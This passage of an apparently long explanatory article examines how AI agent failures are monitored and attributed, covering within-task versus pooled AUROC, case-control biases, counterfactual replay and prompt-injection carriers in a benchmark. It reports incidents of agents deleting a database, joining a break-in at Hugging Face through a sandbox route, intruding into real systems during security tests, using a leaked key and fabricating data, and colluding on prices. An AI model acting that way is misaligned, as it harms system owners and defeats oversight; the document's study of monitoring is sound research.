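Staff can also create a warning sign by acting on their suspicions. If they distrust one agent, they may log its actions in more detail, so its log will contain more alerts than other agents' logs. If they were right to distrust it, those alerts will correlate with failures but add nothing to what staff already suspected. *Medication safety research by observational study design* describes a similar problem in drug research, called protopathic bias, in which early symptoms of an outcome lead to the exposure under study, such as a prescription. The hospital software that seemed to predict sepsis may have had this problem. To avoid it, an investigator can count only the alerts that standard logging would have recorded for every agent.

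Finally, usage and capabilities both rise over time. If the company with the coding agent expands from 1,000 runs a month to 4,000 and nothing else changes, bursts of errors will rise from 180 a month to 720 and deletions from 19 to 76. The two monthly counts would rise together even if bursts had nothing to do with deletions. Dividing by the number of runs solves that problem, but a more capable agent may also get harder work and wider permissions, which could raise both rates. Comparing the agent with its own past doesn't help much, because it removes confounders that stay fixed but not those that change over time. *Medication safety research by observational study design* makes the same point about patients. It's better to compare runs from the same weeks.

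### A predictor that never sees the run

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much of the apparent skill of failure monitors could come from task difficulty. The study used records in which the same agent had attempted the same task several times.

One agent made ten attempts at each of two bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. It fixed the first bug nine times and the second only once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs themselves could give every attempt at the first bug a failure risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9.

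Pairing each of the 10 failed runs with each of the 10 successful ones gives 100 pairs. The AUROC is the fraction of these pairs in which the failed run has the higher risk score, counting each tie as half.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second bug | First bug | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| First bug | Second bug | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| First bug | First bug | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
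| Second bug | Second bug | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The AUROC over all 20 runs is 90/100, or 0.900, which most people would consider very good. Within each bug it is 0.500, because every attempt at the same bug has the same score. The predictor identifies the harder bug but can't help anyone decide which attempt to stop.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues call the first figure the *pooled AUROC* and the second the *within-task AUROC*. They define a *unit* as one model working on one task, and split the pooled figure into two parts:

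A_pool = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same unit, and A_cross is the AUROC over the remaining pairs. In the example, w is 18/100 and A_cross is 81/82, or 0.988. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90, as before.

With more tasks, w becomes tiny, because every new task adds pairs with all the others. If a benchmark contained 250 copies of this pair of bugs, w would be (250 × 18)/(2,500 × 2,500), or 0.07 percent. In a benchmark with only one attempt per task, w is zero. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that a pooled AUROC from such a benchmark, however high, can't by itself show that a monitor's scores reflect anything about the attempt itself.

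A monitor can get a high pooled AUROC by recognising failing runs or by recognising which task a run came from. Either ability can help it rank pairs from different tasks correctly, so we can't tell from a high score alone which one it used.

### How much monitors know about the run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied this split to four collections of agent runs:

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Share of runs that failed | Share of pairs from the same unit |
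|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 83% | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 52% | 0.003% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 58% | 0.009% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 10,000 | 500 | 2 | Not stated | 0.07% for one model |

In every collection, more than 99.93 percent of the pairs compared different units. Most of the tasks involve programming, though LiveClawBench covers ten domains.

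The researchers trained their own monitors on the first few turns of a run, where a turn is one step by the agent. They made sure that no task appeared in both the training and the test data. These are the results for SWE-agent:

| What the predictor used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
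| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only the unit's failure rate | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The last row shows a larger-scale version of the Django predictor. It has by far the highest pooled score, though it uses no data from the run. It needs results from other attempts at the same task, which a new task doesn't have. But on LiveClawBench, a predictor that used only each task's domain and difficulty label scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for monitors that read the run.

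Other developers' monitors did no better early in a run. The researchers rebuilt one called Automata and matched its published pooled score on complete runs, about 0.80. After one turn, its within-task AUROC was 0.51. On SWE-rebench, a monitor called EarlyEval reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had acted, when its predictions could only have been based on the task. After one step, its within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52. Probes of the model's internal activations averaged 0.51.

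The signal grows as a run continues. Short runs drop out of the later rows of the table, which could make the trend misleading, but within-task AUROC also rose in a fixed set of 63,657 runs that all lasted at least ten turns, from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. It was also higher for weaker agents. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, it was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. On SWE-rebench, where the agent used a fairly strong model, it was still 0.50 after twenty turns. The models differ in more than ability, so the link between ability and AUROC is only an association. If it holds for newer models, the failures of the best agents will be the hardest to predict.

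These results also help explain the confusing findings on run length. With the model and task fixed, the length of the run so far had an AUROC of 0.50 during the first ten turns, no better than chance, but its pooled AUROC was higher than the best activation probe's.

Bulut found a similar pattern in single answers to mathematics problems. A probe of a model's activations after four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the figure in an earlier paper. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers, the same probe scored 0.496, which is about chance. A follow-up check found a clear signal in three of those problems, where wrong answers were rare. In two of the three, the wrong answers were also much shorter than the right ones.

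Neither study rules out early signs of failure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate that they could have missed a signal with a within-task AUROC of up to about 0.55 in one of their collections. Their conclusion that the early signal is weak seems right for these agents and monitors.

### Choosing tasks and stopping runs

Predicting which tasks will fail is still useful for deciding where to use computing power. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a fixed token budget and counted how many of 500 tasks each policy solved. With 2 million tokens, a policy that took the tasks in turn solved 53. A policy that favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token, using a different model's results as its starting point, solved 162. This was close to the 173 solved by a policy given the true success rates. The gain is probably somewhat smaller in practice,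 because the second policy also used each task's average token use from the complete records. This approach also doesn't help someone who needs a particular hard task done.

Stopping runs early was much less useful than choosing among tasks. In a test with the other model, a similar policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, depending on the budget, when the Automata monitor was added at turn five. This difference could be due to chance. Using the monitor without choosing among tasks led to 17 to 49 fewer solved tasks than choosing among them without a monitor.

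The researchers then simulated better monitors to see how good one would have to be for early stopping to help. Stopping runs at turn five began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens. Later stopping may work better. The researchers mention a system called FailFast–RestartSmart, which suppresses alarms during the first 20 steps and whose developers report saving 15 to 20 percent of tokens.

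The 0.84 to 0.93 range applies to saving tokens on these benchmarks, where a failure means an unsolved task and wrongly stopping a run wastes the work already done. It isn't a minimum standard for safety monitors. Under the rule that weighs the burden of a response against the loss it prevents, a much weaker monitor might be worth having if its alarm could save a customer database.

### Choosing data by its distance from the failure

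Matching failed runs with similar successful ones doesn't help if the investigator then compares the wrong part of each run. In medicine, a *case-control study* looks back at the records of people who had an outcome and people who didn't, much as an investigator compares the logs of failed and healthy runs. *Temporal bias in case-control design* (Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes a common error in these studies, in which researchers select data by its distance from the outcome, such as records from three months before a diagnosis. A doctor can't select data this way, because nobody knows in advance which patients are three months from a diagnosis.

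Researchers demonstrated the problem by predicting childbirth from insurance claims. They trained models on one month of records from three months before each birth, along with records from matched women who didn't give birth. The models did well on other data chosen the same way, but much worse when the researchers gave them every woman's records from January and asked who would give birth that year. Most women who gave birth in the last three months of the year weren't yet pregnant in January, or had only just conceived, and the models predicted with high confidence that they would not give birth. The more complex type of model did better than the simpler one on the artificial test but worse on the realistic one, so a more sophisticated model wouldn't have solved the problem.

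An investigator makes the same mistake by training a monitor on the ten minutes before each deletion. The monitor may learn to recognise the agent's last preparations. Its risk score would then be low at minute 5 of a run that ends in a deletion at minute 51, and someone might mistake that score for a forecast of the whole run. Predicting whether a failure will occur within the next ten minutes is fine, as long as the monitor is tested on every minute of every run.

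The bias can also exaggerate a sign's strength. Yuan and colleagues examined a reported link between heart attacks and a blood protein measured at the time of the attack. The patients' earlier levels were unknown, so the team simulated several possibilities. If the protein had risen gradually, samples from random earlier times would have shown an association only 17 to 64 percent as large as the reported one. To avoid the bias, they suggest taking case data from randomly chosen times before the event, or starting from a date that anyone could identify at the time. For an agent, that starting point could be minute 10 of every run still going.

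Failed and healthy runs also need equal time to show the warning sign. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes a study in which statins seemed to protect against lung cancer. The researchers had counted statin use only up to the diagnosis in patients with cancer, but over a longer period in the others, who therefore had more time to start taking statins. The same bias can arise with agent logs. If bursts of errors occur at random, once every 100 minutes on average, a run that ends in a deletion at minute 51 has a 40 percent chance of containing a burst, while a healthy two-hour run has a 70 percent chance. Comparing such runs would make bursts seem to protect against deletions, when the difference comes only from the length of the runs.

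The usual solution is to give the comparison case the same cut-off. *Use of drugs for hyperlipidaemia and diabetes* compared each brain tumour patient with patients who had no tumour by the date of that diagnosis. For the deletion at minute 51, an investigator would choose runs that were still going at minute 51 without a deletion, and count bursts in every run up to that minute.

As with lead times, the cut-off has to be in minutes or steps rather than a percentage of the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect of using a percentage. Automata had an AUROC of 0.63 when given the first 25 percent of each run, but 0.57 when given a similar number of turns fixed in advance. The final length of the run, which is not available to a monitor during the run, had an AUROC of 0.61 by itself.

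### A pattern built into the benchmark

How a dataset is assembled can also create a pattern. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, studied how malicious instructions reach agents that then act unsafely. They used ActBench, a safety benchmark with 300 pairs of tasks, each with a harmless version and a version containing planted instructions. They could identify what carried the instructions in 266 pairs.

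The agents acted unsafely in 9,199 of the attack runs, and in 84.9 percent of those the instructions had come in a response from a service the agent was using. This looks like strong evidence that service responses are the most dangerous carrier. But the benchmark's designers had put the instructions in a service response in 225 of the 266 pairs, or 84.6 percent. The rates of unsafe behaviour were almost the same:

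| Carrier | Task pairs | Attack runs | Unsafe runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service response | 225 | 13,500 | 7,810 | 58% |
| Local file, memory or tool description | 41 | 2,460 | 1,389 | 56% |

Pakhomov and Nijkamp adjusted for the type of attack and unsafe behaviour, and estimated that the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high with service responses as with the other carrier. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so either carrier could be more dangerous.

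They also counted only the runs where they could find when the agent first saw the instructions. Local carriers then looked worse, at 66 percent against 58. But they could find that moment in 97 percent of the runs with service responses and only 69 percent of the others, so the difference may come from which runs they excluded. They concluded that the data couldn't show an effect in either direction.

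### Making a fair comparison

To test whether a sign says something about the run itself, an investigator can proceed like this:

1. Match each failed run with successful runs of the same task by the same system, meaning the same model version, surrounding software, settings and permissions, from about the same weeks.
2. Cut every run off at the same elapsed time or number of steps, and use only what the log contained by then.
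3. Build a baseline predictor that can't see the proposed precursor. It can use the task, the system and the failure rate of earlier attempts.
4. Add the precursor to the baseline and report how much the prediction improves, both overall and within tasks.

In the invented case, the important difference between systems was the configuration file. Let z stand for the file. The investigator compares runs with and without a burst separately for each file, and weights each difference by how common that file is:

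Adjusted difference = sum over z of P(z) × [P(deletion | burst, z) − P(deletion | no burst, z)]

This gives 0.1 × (10% − 10%) + 0.9 × (1% − 1%) = 0. Without the adjustment, runs with a burst had a deletion rate 3.8 percentage points higher than runs without one.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report a comparison of this kind for LiveClawBench. The failure rate of a unit's other attempts gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894, features from the complete run gave 0.726, and the two together gave 0.923. Adding the run features to the failure rate therefore raised the AUROC by 0.029, much less than the 0.726 might suggest, and didn't improve the average squared error of the predicted probabilities.

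Leaving out the current run's own outcome when calculating such a baseline is right for a pooled comparison, but it gives meaningless results within a task. For the first Django bug, one of ten attempts failed. The failed attempt's estimated failure rate is 0/9, because the other nine succeeded. Each successful attempt's estimate is 1/9, because one of the other nine failed. The baseline therefore ranks the failed run as the safest, and Bulut shows that the within-task AUROC of such a score is always zero. The correct reference within a task is an AUROC of 0.5.

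Matching works poorly when failures are rare, because a task helps only if it has both failed and successful attempts. If each attempt fails with probability q, the chance that r independent attempts include both outcomes is

1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r

If attempts at a task fail independently, the chance of seeing at least one failure in ten attempts is 18 percent when the failure rate is 2 percent, but only 1 percent when it is one in a thousand. When failures are that rare, the investigator may have to match runs within broader groups of similar tasks, which leaves some differences in difficulty.

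For a single event such as the break-in at Hugging Face, there may be no matching failure. One could instead compare the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack with the roughly 500 that used the same message board in the same few days but didn't join. But the agents read each other's messages, so they aren't 1,200 independent cases, and the comparison could only suggest why some agents joined. It couldn't show why the attack began.

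Matching also can't remove a confounder that nobody recorded. To claim that the precursor caused the failure, an investigator will usually need to change that step and rerun the system.

### Adjusting for consequences of the precursor

Adjusting for everything in the log can make the estimate of a causal effect worse, because some entries are consequences of the precursor. In the first story about the coding agent, repeated errors led it to decide that the database was corrupt, write a plan to rebuild it and then delete the database. If an investigator compares only runs with the same written plan, the errors may seem harmless, although they started the sequence.

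Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null* that adjusting for a variable through which a cause acts can exaggerate or reverse the estimated effect, though researchers often assume that it only makes effects look smaller. In their simulated population, education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall, even though it also lowered the risk by reducing smoking. Adjusting for smoking removed this protective effect, and the estimate rose to 13 points.

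Something similar could happen with the agent if bursts of errors prompt an engineer to check the run, and the check prevents some deletions. Adjusting for checks would then make bursts look more dangerous than they are with the engineer on duty. In general, adjusting for a consequence of the precursor shrinks the estimate if that consequence affects the outcome in the same direction as the precursor's other effects, and increases the estimate or changes its sign if the direction is opposite.

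Selecting runs can bias a comparison in the same way as adjusting for a variable. Suppose the company's staff review a run only if it had a burst of errors or a deletion. Of the 1,000 runs, they would review the 180 with a burst, 9 of which ended in a deletion, and the 10 that ended in a deletion without a burst. Among the reviewed runs, the deletion rate is 5 percent with a burst and 100 percent without. Bursts seem to prevent deletions only because of how the company chose runs to review.

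For a causal question, the investigator should adjust for things that were settled before the precursor occurred, such as the task, the model version and the configuration file, but not for things that came afterwards, such as the final length of the run, later human checks and the decision to file a report. An alarm only has to predict the failure, so its baseline can include anything in the log by the time it goes off, even consequences of the precursor. If the agent has already written down a plan to delete the database, an earlier burst of errors may add nothing to the prediction, but an alarm based on those errors could have gone off several minutes sooner.

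## Testing whether the precursor caused the failure

To find out whether the burst of tool errors led the coding agent to delete the database, engineers would have to restart the agent from the same point without the errors and see how often it still deleted anything. Much of the research on *failure attribution*, the task of finding the step that made an agent fail, uses an easier method, in which a person or a language model reads the log of the failed run and names the step.

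The usual definition of the step that caused a failure is counterfactual. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *decisive* if replacing the action with a correct one, keeping all earlier steps and letting the rest of the run unfold correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. The step to find is the earliest decisive error. This definition assumes that the agent makes no more mistakes after the correction. A real agent might still fail later, so a step can count as decisive even if correcting it would rarely have saved the run.

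### Judging a counterfactual by reading

Few researchers carry out the correction that the definition describes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp quote the developers of AgentLocate, an attribution system, who adopt this definition but say their judge "does not execute" the counterfactual and instead reasons about it from the log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also had two language models classify 41 papers on failure analysis. One model found a single paper whose researchers restored a run midway and continued it with the same agent, and the other found three.

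A judge who reads only failed runs also has no successful runs to compare them with. One widely used list of failure types includes poor checking of results, but its developers report that poor checking is also frequent in successful runs.

Failed runs also contain many mistakes that did no lasting harm. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or between seven and eight per run. Each run had one critical error, and of the other 331, the agent later repaired 62 percent, 31 percent persisted to the end, and 7 percent went unrepaired but made no difference. A judge told to prefer the earliest candidate would often pick a mistake that the agent later repaired, substituting order in time for evidence of cause. The definition should use "earliest" only to choose among steps already shown to be decisive. Qi and colleagues reject an earliest-candidate rule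 for this reason, although in their own system a language model still makes the final choice by reading.

The best-known test of such judges is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents. The best method at the time named the annotated step in only about 14 percent of runs (Shah, 2026, *Causal Agent Replay*). Newer models do better. Qi and colleagues gave the logs to seven, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models found the annotated step in 12 to 28 percent of the hand-built cases and 29 to 47 percent of the automatically generated ones. On coding runs that averaged 120 steps, they found it in 7 to 17 percent.

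*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) points out that several benchmarks measure only whether the judge agrees with the annotators, who had to imagine what a correction would have done.

### Failures that researchers caused on purpose

*Who&When Pro* (2026), the successor to Who&When, has better labels because Liu, Xi and colleagues produced the failures themselves. They replayed a successful run exactly up to some step, injected an error there and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept a case only if the injection turned success into failure. The dataset contains 12,326 failed runs, each with a known faulty step.

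These labels come from interventions, but a label could still be wrong if the agent sometimes fails by chance. Suppose an agent fails in 20 percent of its continuations, with or without an injected error. If researchers injected harmless errors into 100 successful runs, about 20 would still fail and enter the dataset with a harmless step labelled as the cause. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by also continuing each run from the same point without the injected error.

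A judge can also find an injected error without working out its effects. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text-based household games. Because of how the errors were injected, the agent's written reasoning appeared at every step up to and including the error and, in all but one run, at no step after it. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore found the error 99.7 percent of the time.

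Xu and Gao then filled in the missing reasoning after the error with plausible text about the task. They did not move the error, so a judge that had found it should have given the same answer.

| Method | Accuracy on the original runs | Points lost after the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on the labels (two versions) | 99.7–100% | 97.7 and 99.0 |
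| Qwen3-8B trained on the labels (two versions) | 99.7–100% | 35.7 and 30.9 |
| Word classifier that reads each step alone | 100% | 9.0 |

The trained judges had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. The word classifier couldn't use that clue because it scored each step separately, but it still found every error in the original runs. It also found 95 percent of the errors in a second agent system whose reasoning continued to the end, so injected errors apparently have a recognisable style.

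This matters when investigating failures that nobody injected. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a classifier that saw only the words of the current turn found 66 percent of injected errors but 20 percent of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48 percent of the injected errors and 55 percent of the natural ones. The two kinds of failure came from somewhat different tasks, which explains part of the contrast. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution on the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro as "nearly saturated", but the high scores may partly come from recognising injections.

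### Rerunning one step many times

*Counterfactual replay* carries out the experiment instead of imagining it. An engineer restores a run to an earlier step, changes one thing and executes it forward. Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, does this for language model agents. It represents a run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Before each action, the agent is in a state s, which includes its instructions and everything it has seen so far. The language model draws an action a at random from those likely in that state, and the tool returns o. The outcome of the run gets a score y between 0 and 1. Each part of the run depends on the earlier parts, so the run is a causal model, and an engineer can intervene on any part of it.

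The simplest intervention is to rerun the agent from step k under the same conditions. The software keeps the recorded actions before step k, has the agent choose again at step k, and lets it continue to the end. It repeats this K times, because the agent might choose differently each time, and reports the share of reruns that ended badly, with a confidence interval.

Suppose the coding agent decided, after the tool errors, that the database was corrupt. It makes that decision 30 percent of the time from this state, and always carries it out. With the same tool errors replayed each time and 20 reruns per step, the results might be:

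| Step where the agent chooses again | Reruns ending in a deletion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the task file | 6 of 20 | 15–52% |
| 2. Plan to delete and rebuild | 6 of 20 | 15–52% |
| 3. Issue the deletion command | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| 4. Write a report | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |

Rerunning the agent from step 1, where it opens the task file, also makes it choose again at step 2, where it makes the plan and decides on the deletion. This makes opening the file look as important as making the plan, though it isn't. The measured effect of every early step includes the effect of any important choice that comes later, so we can't identify the cause from the size of the effect.

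Shah's solution is the *point-of-commitment rule*, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the table, this is step 2, and choosing again at a later step no longer saves the database.

A weakness of the rule, which the table doesn't show, is that the step it selects can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent has a 2 percent chance of backing out when it is about to issue the command. With 20 reruns, there is a 67 percent chance that it never backs out, and the rule then selects the plan. With 1,000 reruns, the software would almost certainly detect the effect and select the command instead. The rule finds the last step at which the reruns show that the agent could have turned back. That step may be far from the earliest decisive error, so two investigators who use these two definitions can blame different steps even if they agree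 on the facts.

Having the agent choose again also can't test a precursor that the agent didn't choose, such as a tool error, which comes from the environment. Shah's software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the agent's history, or swap in a different model. To test the burst of errors, an engineer would restore the run to minute 39 and compare two sets of reruns, one with the recorded errors and one in which the calls succeed. If the errors made the agent think the database was corrupt, the second set should have fewer deletions. If the wrong configuration file caused both the errors and the deletion, the two sets should have about the same number. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the deletion rate from 5 to 1 percent, the engineer would need about 280 reruns in each set.

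The edit has to leave the agent's history and environment consistent with each other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn against pairing a repaired history with a damaged environment. If the log tells the agent that its calls succeeded but the tables were never written, the agent is in a situation that could not have arisen, and its behaviour there is weak evidence about the original run. An engineer can avoid this by restoring the run to a point before the errors and preventing them from happening.

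Other researchers have run similar experiments and found effects that nobody could have established by reading the logs. In one that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, coding agents worked through a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9 percent when researchers reset the code to a correct version before each bug, and 36.5 percent when they inherited the results of their own earlier work. In another experiment, researchers kept the wording of a wrong claim the same and changed only who appeared to have made it. This raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points.

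### Two steps that fail together

Some failures need two mistakes. For example, the coding agent might lose the data only if it both plans to delete the database and skips the check for a recent backup. Shah built a synthetic case like this with three steps. Two of them each go wrong with probability 0.3 when the agent chooses again, and the run fails only if both go wrong. The third step has no effect.

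The probability of failure is 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3) if neither step is held as it was in the failed run, 0.3 if one is held, and 1 if both are. Together, the two mistakes raise the probability by 0.91. Each mistake's share of that increase depends on whether the other step is also held. Holding the first step adds 0.21 if the second is free to vary, and 0.70 if the second is held at its mistake.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages over the orders in which the steps could be added:

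credit for each step = ½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455

The two credits add up to 0.91, the whole effect. Shah's software estimated them at 0.44 and 0.45 from random reruns, with about zero for the irrelevant step. Resampling one step at a time would give the first step an effect of 0.91, because it also resamples the second, and the second step an effect of 0.70. Those add up to 1.61, far more than the total effect.

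Shapley values divide responsibility for a failure, but someone who wants to prevent it needs to know the effect of changing one step while leaving the other alone. If the agent always checked for a backup, this failure could not occur. An engineer could misread a credit of 0.455 as meaning that fixing one step would prevent only about half of these failures.

Shah tested the method only on two synthetic models with a known answer, so its accuracy on real failures is unknown. The demonstrations with language models use simulated tools, because a real refund or deletion can't be repeated safely. The arithmetic is sound, but a real agent may take hundreds of steps, and assessing its outcome may require a fallible judge.

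### A repair is not always a cause

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, use a more generous test. For each step in a failed run, a language model that has seen why the run failed writes three corrected versions. The step is "causally responsible" if at least one of them turns the failure into a success:

score(step) = 1 if any of the 3 replacements succeeds, otherwise 0

CausalFlow reports repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43 percent, across four sets of tasks. It executed the repaired runs in only one set, which consisted of Python programming problems. Most of the repairs (354) came from the other three sets, where a model predicted whether the repaired run would succeed.

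A successful replacement shows that the outcome could still be changed at that step, but it doesn't show that the original step was a mistake. Suppose someone replaced the coding agent's final report with a command that restored the database from a backup. The run would end well and the report would score 1, even though the report didn't cause the deletion. Likewise, a model that knows about the failure can write a replacement that solves the whole problem in one step, wherever the problem started.

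Taking the best of three attempts also makes success by chance more likely. If the later steps are random and any fresh continuation succeeds 30 percent of the time, at least one of three will succeed with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. An ordinary step would then usually pass the test. To show that the correction itself caused the success, researchers need reruns with a harmless edit at the same step, and with the correction at a different step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that another system, REFLECT, includes both kinds of control.

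Repairing a failed run doesn't require identifying a suspected step first. On the Python problems, Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its whole answer, repaired 80 percent of failures, while CausalFlow repaired 41 percent with smaller edits.

*ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark that scores diagnoses by replaying them, is more careful about this. It gives credit for an intervention that works, and states that such an intervention need not target the earliest cause. The difference may not matter to a company that only wants its agents to finish their tasks, but it matters to an investigator who has to say whether the burst of errors led to the deletion. Rescuing the run at minute 45 doesn't show whether it did.

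### Checking that the restored run is the same run

All these experiments assume that the engineer can restore the agent and its environment to an earlier moment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers should have to demonstrate this. Under their standard, a researcher who claims that something in an agent's history caused it to fail would freeze the run partway, change only the suspected part of the history, and run both versions. The researcher would also publish a *replay certificate*, the measured rate at which unchanged restored runs agree with the original. The standard also accepts a less demanding method if its developers have validated it against such experiments. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no certificate reported for any of the existing methods they reviewed, including Shah's.

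Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that copies restored from a snapshot can match each other without matching the live run. In a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, they saved snapshots of 24 states and restored five copies of each. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model added variation. The five copies behaved identically in all 24 states, which most engineers would accept as proof that the restoration worked. But the copies differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

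The snapshots did not record the random number generator's position. Each copy started the generator from the same place, so the copies all drew the same tool failures, but the live run was already further along in the sequence. Its failures matched the copies' about as often as two unrelated sequences would. Once the snapshots included the generator's position, every copy matched the live run.

To find out what would have happened on that one night, engineers need to reproduce the same tool failures at the same moments. To test whether a burst of errors raises the probability of deletion, they can let the failures vary, as long as both sets of reruns start from the same restored state and there are enough reruns. In either case, they should check that unedited reruns end in a deletion about as often as comparable live runs.

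The mismatch may also have no practical effect. The final result of the task was the same in all 24 states, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test whether the mismatch would change a language model's behaviour. Testing is also harder with models on a company's servers, because they can give different outputs to identical inputs even at settings meant to remove randomness.

### When replay costs too much

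Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, object that this standard asks too much, because interventions need many extra runs and an environment that can be simulated again from every step, which they call "not practical in most scenarios". They add that correcting a single step misses failures with several contributing errors, and that annotators cannot obtain a perfect replacement action or regenerate the run from it. Their alternative learns the normal pattern of a model's internal activations from 100 successful runs and flags steps of a failed run that depart from it. They report that it is 200 to 5,000 times faster than asking a language model and agrees better with human labels.

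Testing every step of a 100-step run with 20 reruns each would take 2,000 reruns, equal to about 1,000 complete runs because the average rerun covers half the steps. Some environments also can't be restored for a rerun, such as a conversation with a customer or an attack on another company.

But an unusual step is only a candidate for the cause. A burst of errors is unusual whether it led to the deletion or both came from the same wrong file. The objection about several contributing errors applies to methods that change one step at a time, and Shapley values were designed for that problem. An investigator who already has a proposed precursor needs only two sets of reruns from one point, not a test of all 100 steps. Replay also takes little computation in some environments. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses τ-bench, a set of customer service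 tasks scored by the final contents of a database, where recorded actions can be replayed without running a model. A sensible compromise is to use a fast method to choose two or three candidates and test only those with reruns.

### Incidents that nobody can rerun

An investigator studying a break-in at another company may have only one event and no way to repeat it. Asking whether the outcome would have changed without the suspected cause is a good start, but this test gives the wrong answer when another cause would have produced the same outcome.

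Suppose the coding agent deletes the database at minute 51, and a faulty maintenance script is due to delete it at minute 52 if it still exists. The agent causes the loss, because the script has nothing left to delete. But a simple counterfactual test, or a replay with the agent's command blocked, would wrongly suggest that the agent was not the cause, because the script would have deleted the database a minute later.

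Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of actual causation for such cases, which Bonagiri and colleagues cite as an inspiration for CausalFlow. Put simply, an event was an actual cause if, with certain other facts held as they actually were, the outcome would have been different without it. Here the investigator holds fixed the fact that the script deleted nothing. The database would then have survived without the agent's command, so the command was an actual cause, while the script was not because it deleted nothing.

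The distinction affects blame and prevention. The agent caused the loss, but stopping the agent would not have prevented it, so the company also has to fix the script. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face incident, so removing any one of them would probably have changed nothing. That doesn't clear the agents whose commands ran on Hugging Face's servers. For prevention, it is more useful to ask what would have happened without something all the agents shared, such as the route out of the sandbox.

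An investigator needs evidence about the mechanism to choose which facts to hold fixed. They can look for the intermediate steps that an explanation requires, and for steps that would occur only under a rival explanation. If tool errors led the coding agent to conclude that the database was corrupt, the log should contain a diagnosis of corruption between the errors and the deletion. If the wrong file caused the deletion, the log should show the routine clean-up step running against production tables with no such diagnosis.

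The agent's own account of its reasons is weaker evidence than its actions. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) treats that account as a statement that itself needs explaining, because models' written reasoning can misrepresent what drives their behaviour. Its example is Anthropic, whose Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. In July 2026 the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, although the account of what the models did had not changed.

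Lemieux and Abouzeid studied 18 incidents in which agents broke rules. For each incident, they rated their confidence that an agent performed the actions separately from their confidence in the explanation. The second rating can be high only with a controlled comparison or independent corroboration.

| Incident | Confidence that the agent did it | Confidence in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | High | Medium (contested) |
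| Four incidents in Anthropic's security tests | High | Medium (revised) |
| OpenAI model that used a leaked key and made up data | High | Low |
| Price collusion between agents in economic experiments | High | High |

The price collusion case is the only entry with high confidence in both, and it comes from experiments. Ratings like these are judgements, but they keep strong evidence about who acted from making a weak explanation look stronger.

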